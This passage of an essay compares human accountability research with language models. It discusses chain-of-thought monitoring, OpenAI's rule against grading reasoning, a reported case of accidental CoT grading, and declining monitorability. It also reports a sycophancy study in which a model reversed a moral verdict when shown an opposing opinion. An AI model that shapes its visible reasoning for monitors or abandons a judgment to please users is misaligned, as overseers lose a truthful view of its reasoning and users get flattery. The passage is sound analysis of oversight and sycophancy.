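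Someone can still read the reasoning. OpenAI uses separate monitors to check it for misconduct, but their findings do not affect the score. The promise of confidentiality in the 1989 experiment had a similar purpose, since people who expect others to read their thoughts may write for those readers.

The rule is nearly the opposite of Lerner and Tetlock's advice for people, which is to use an audience that cares how a judgment was reached. OpenAI wants to grade only the result during training and leave the reasoning alone so that others can observe it. A model that reaches the right answer through careless reasoning therefore scores as well as one that reasons carefully, and training can't correct a careless habit until it causes a visible mistake.

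OpenAI has not always kept to the rule against grading reasoning. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, a repost of the company's announcement, reports that limited accidental grading affected released models. OpenAI corrected the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Because the exposure was limited, the result is weak evidence about what would happen if developers graded reasoning routinely.

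The rule also does not guarantee that reasoning will stay informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

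### Reputation, effort, embarrassment and commitment

Tetlock's explanation of accountability depends on several facts about people that may not hold for language models. One is that people have reputations to protect. A union negotiator knows that her members will remember a bad deal. A model normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one, unless the product stores it, and an interview announced in the prompt usually never happens. Training does have lasting consequences for a model, but these come from scores on earlier attempts. The agency and the developer do have reputations to protect, so they have a reason to check the model's work.

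Agreeing with a known audience also tempts people because it saves mental effort. A model uses about the same amount of computation per word whether it agrees or disagrees. Developers can discourage long reasoning by rewarding short answers, but a model does not get tired. Hiding the user's view from a model may therefore remove a cue without removing an effort-saving shortcut.

In Tetlock's account, people criticise their own views partly to avoid embarrassment. A model can produce a sentence that sounds anxious because people write such sentences. We cannot tell from that sentence whether anything like nervousness affected the model's verdict, and the experiments on sycophancy do not need to assume that it did.

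The clearest measured difference between people and models is that people who have taken a position and expect to defend it tend to bolster it, while models can abandon a verdict that has already been given. In Huang and Cai's peanut case, the chance that Hermes-3, a released model, would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion. The researchers had written the first verdict, so the model was not quite abandoning its own position. But a person who had just said that poisoning a friend was wrong would be unlikely to change their mind because someone else was fairly confident that it was acceptable.

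A model is also easier to test for bias than a judge because it has no lasting memory. A judge who sees the same dispute twice will recognise it, but the agency could submit the same 500 claims to its model twice, in separate conversations, changing only the tone of the claimants' letters the second time.
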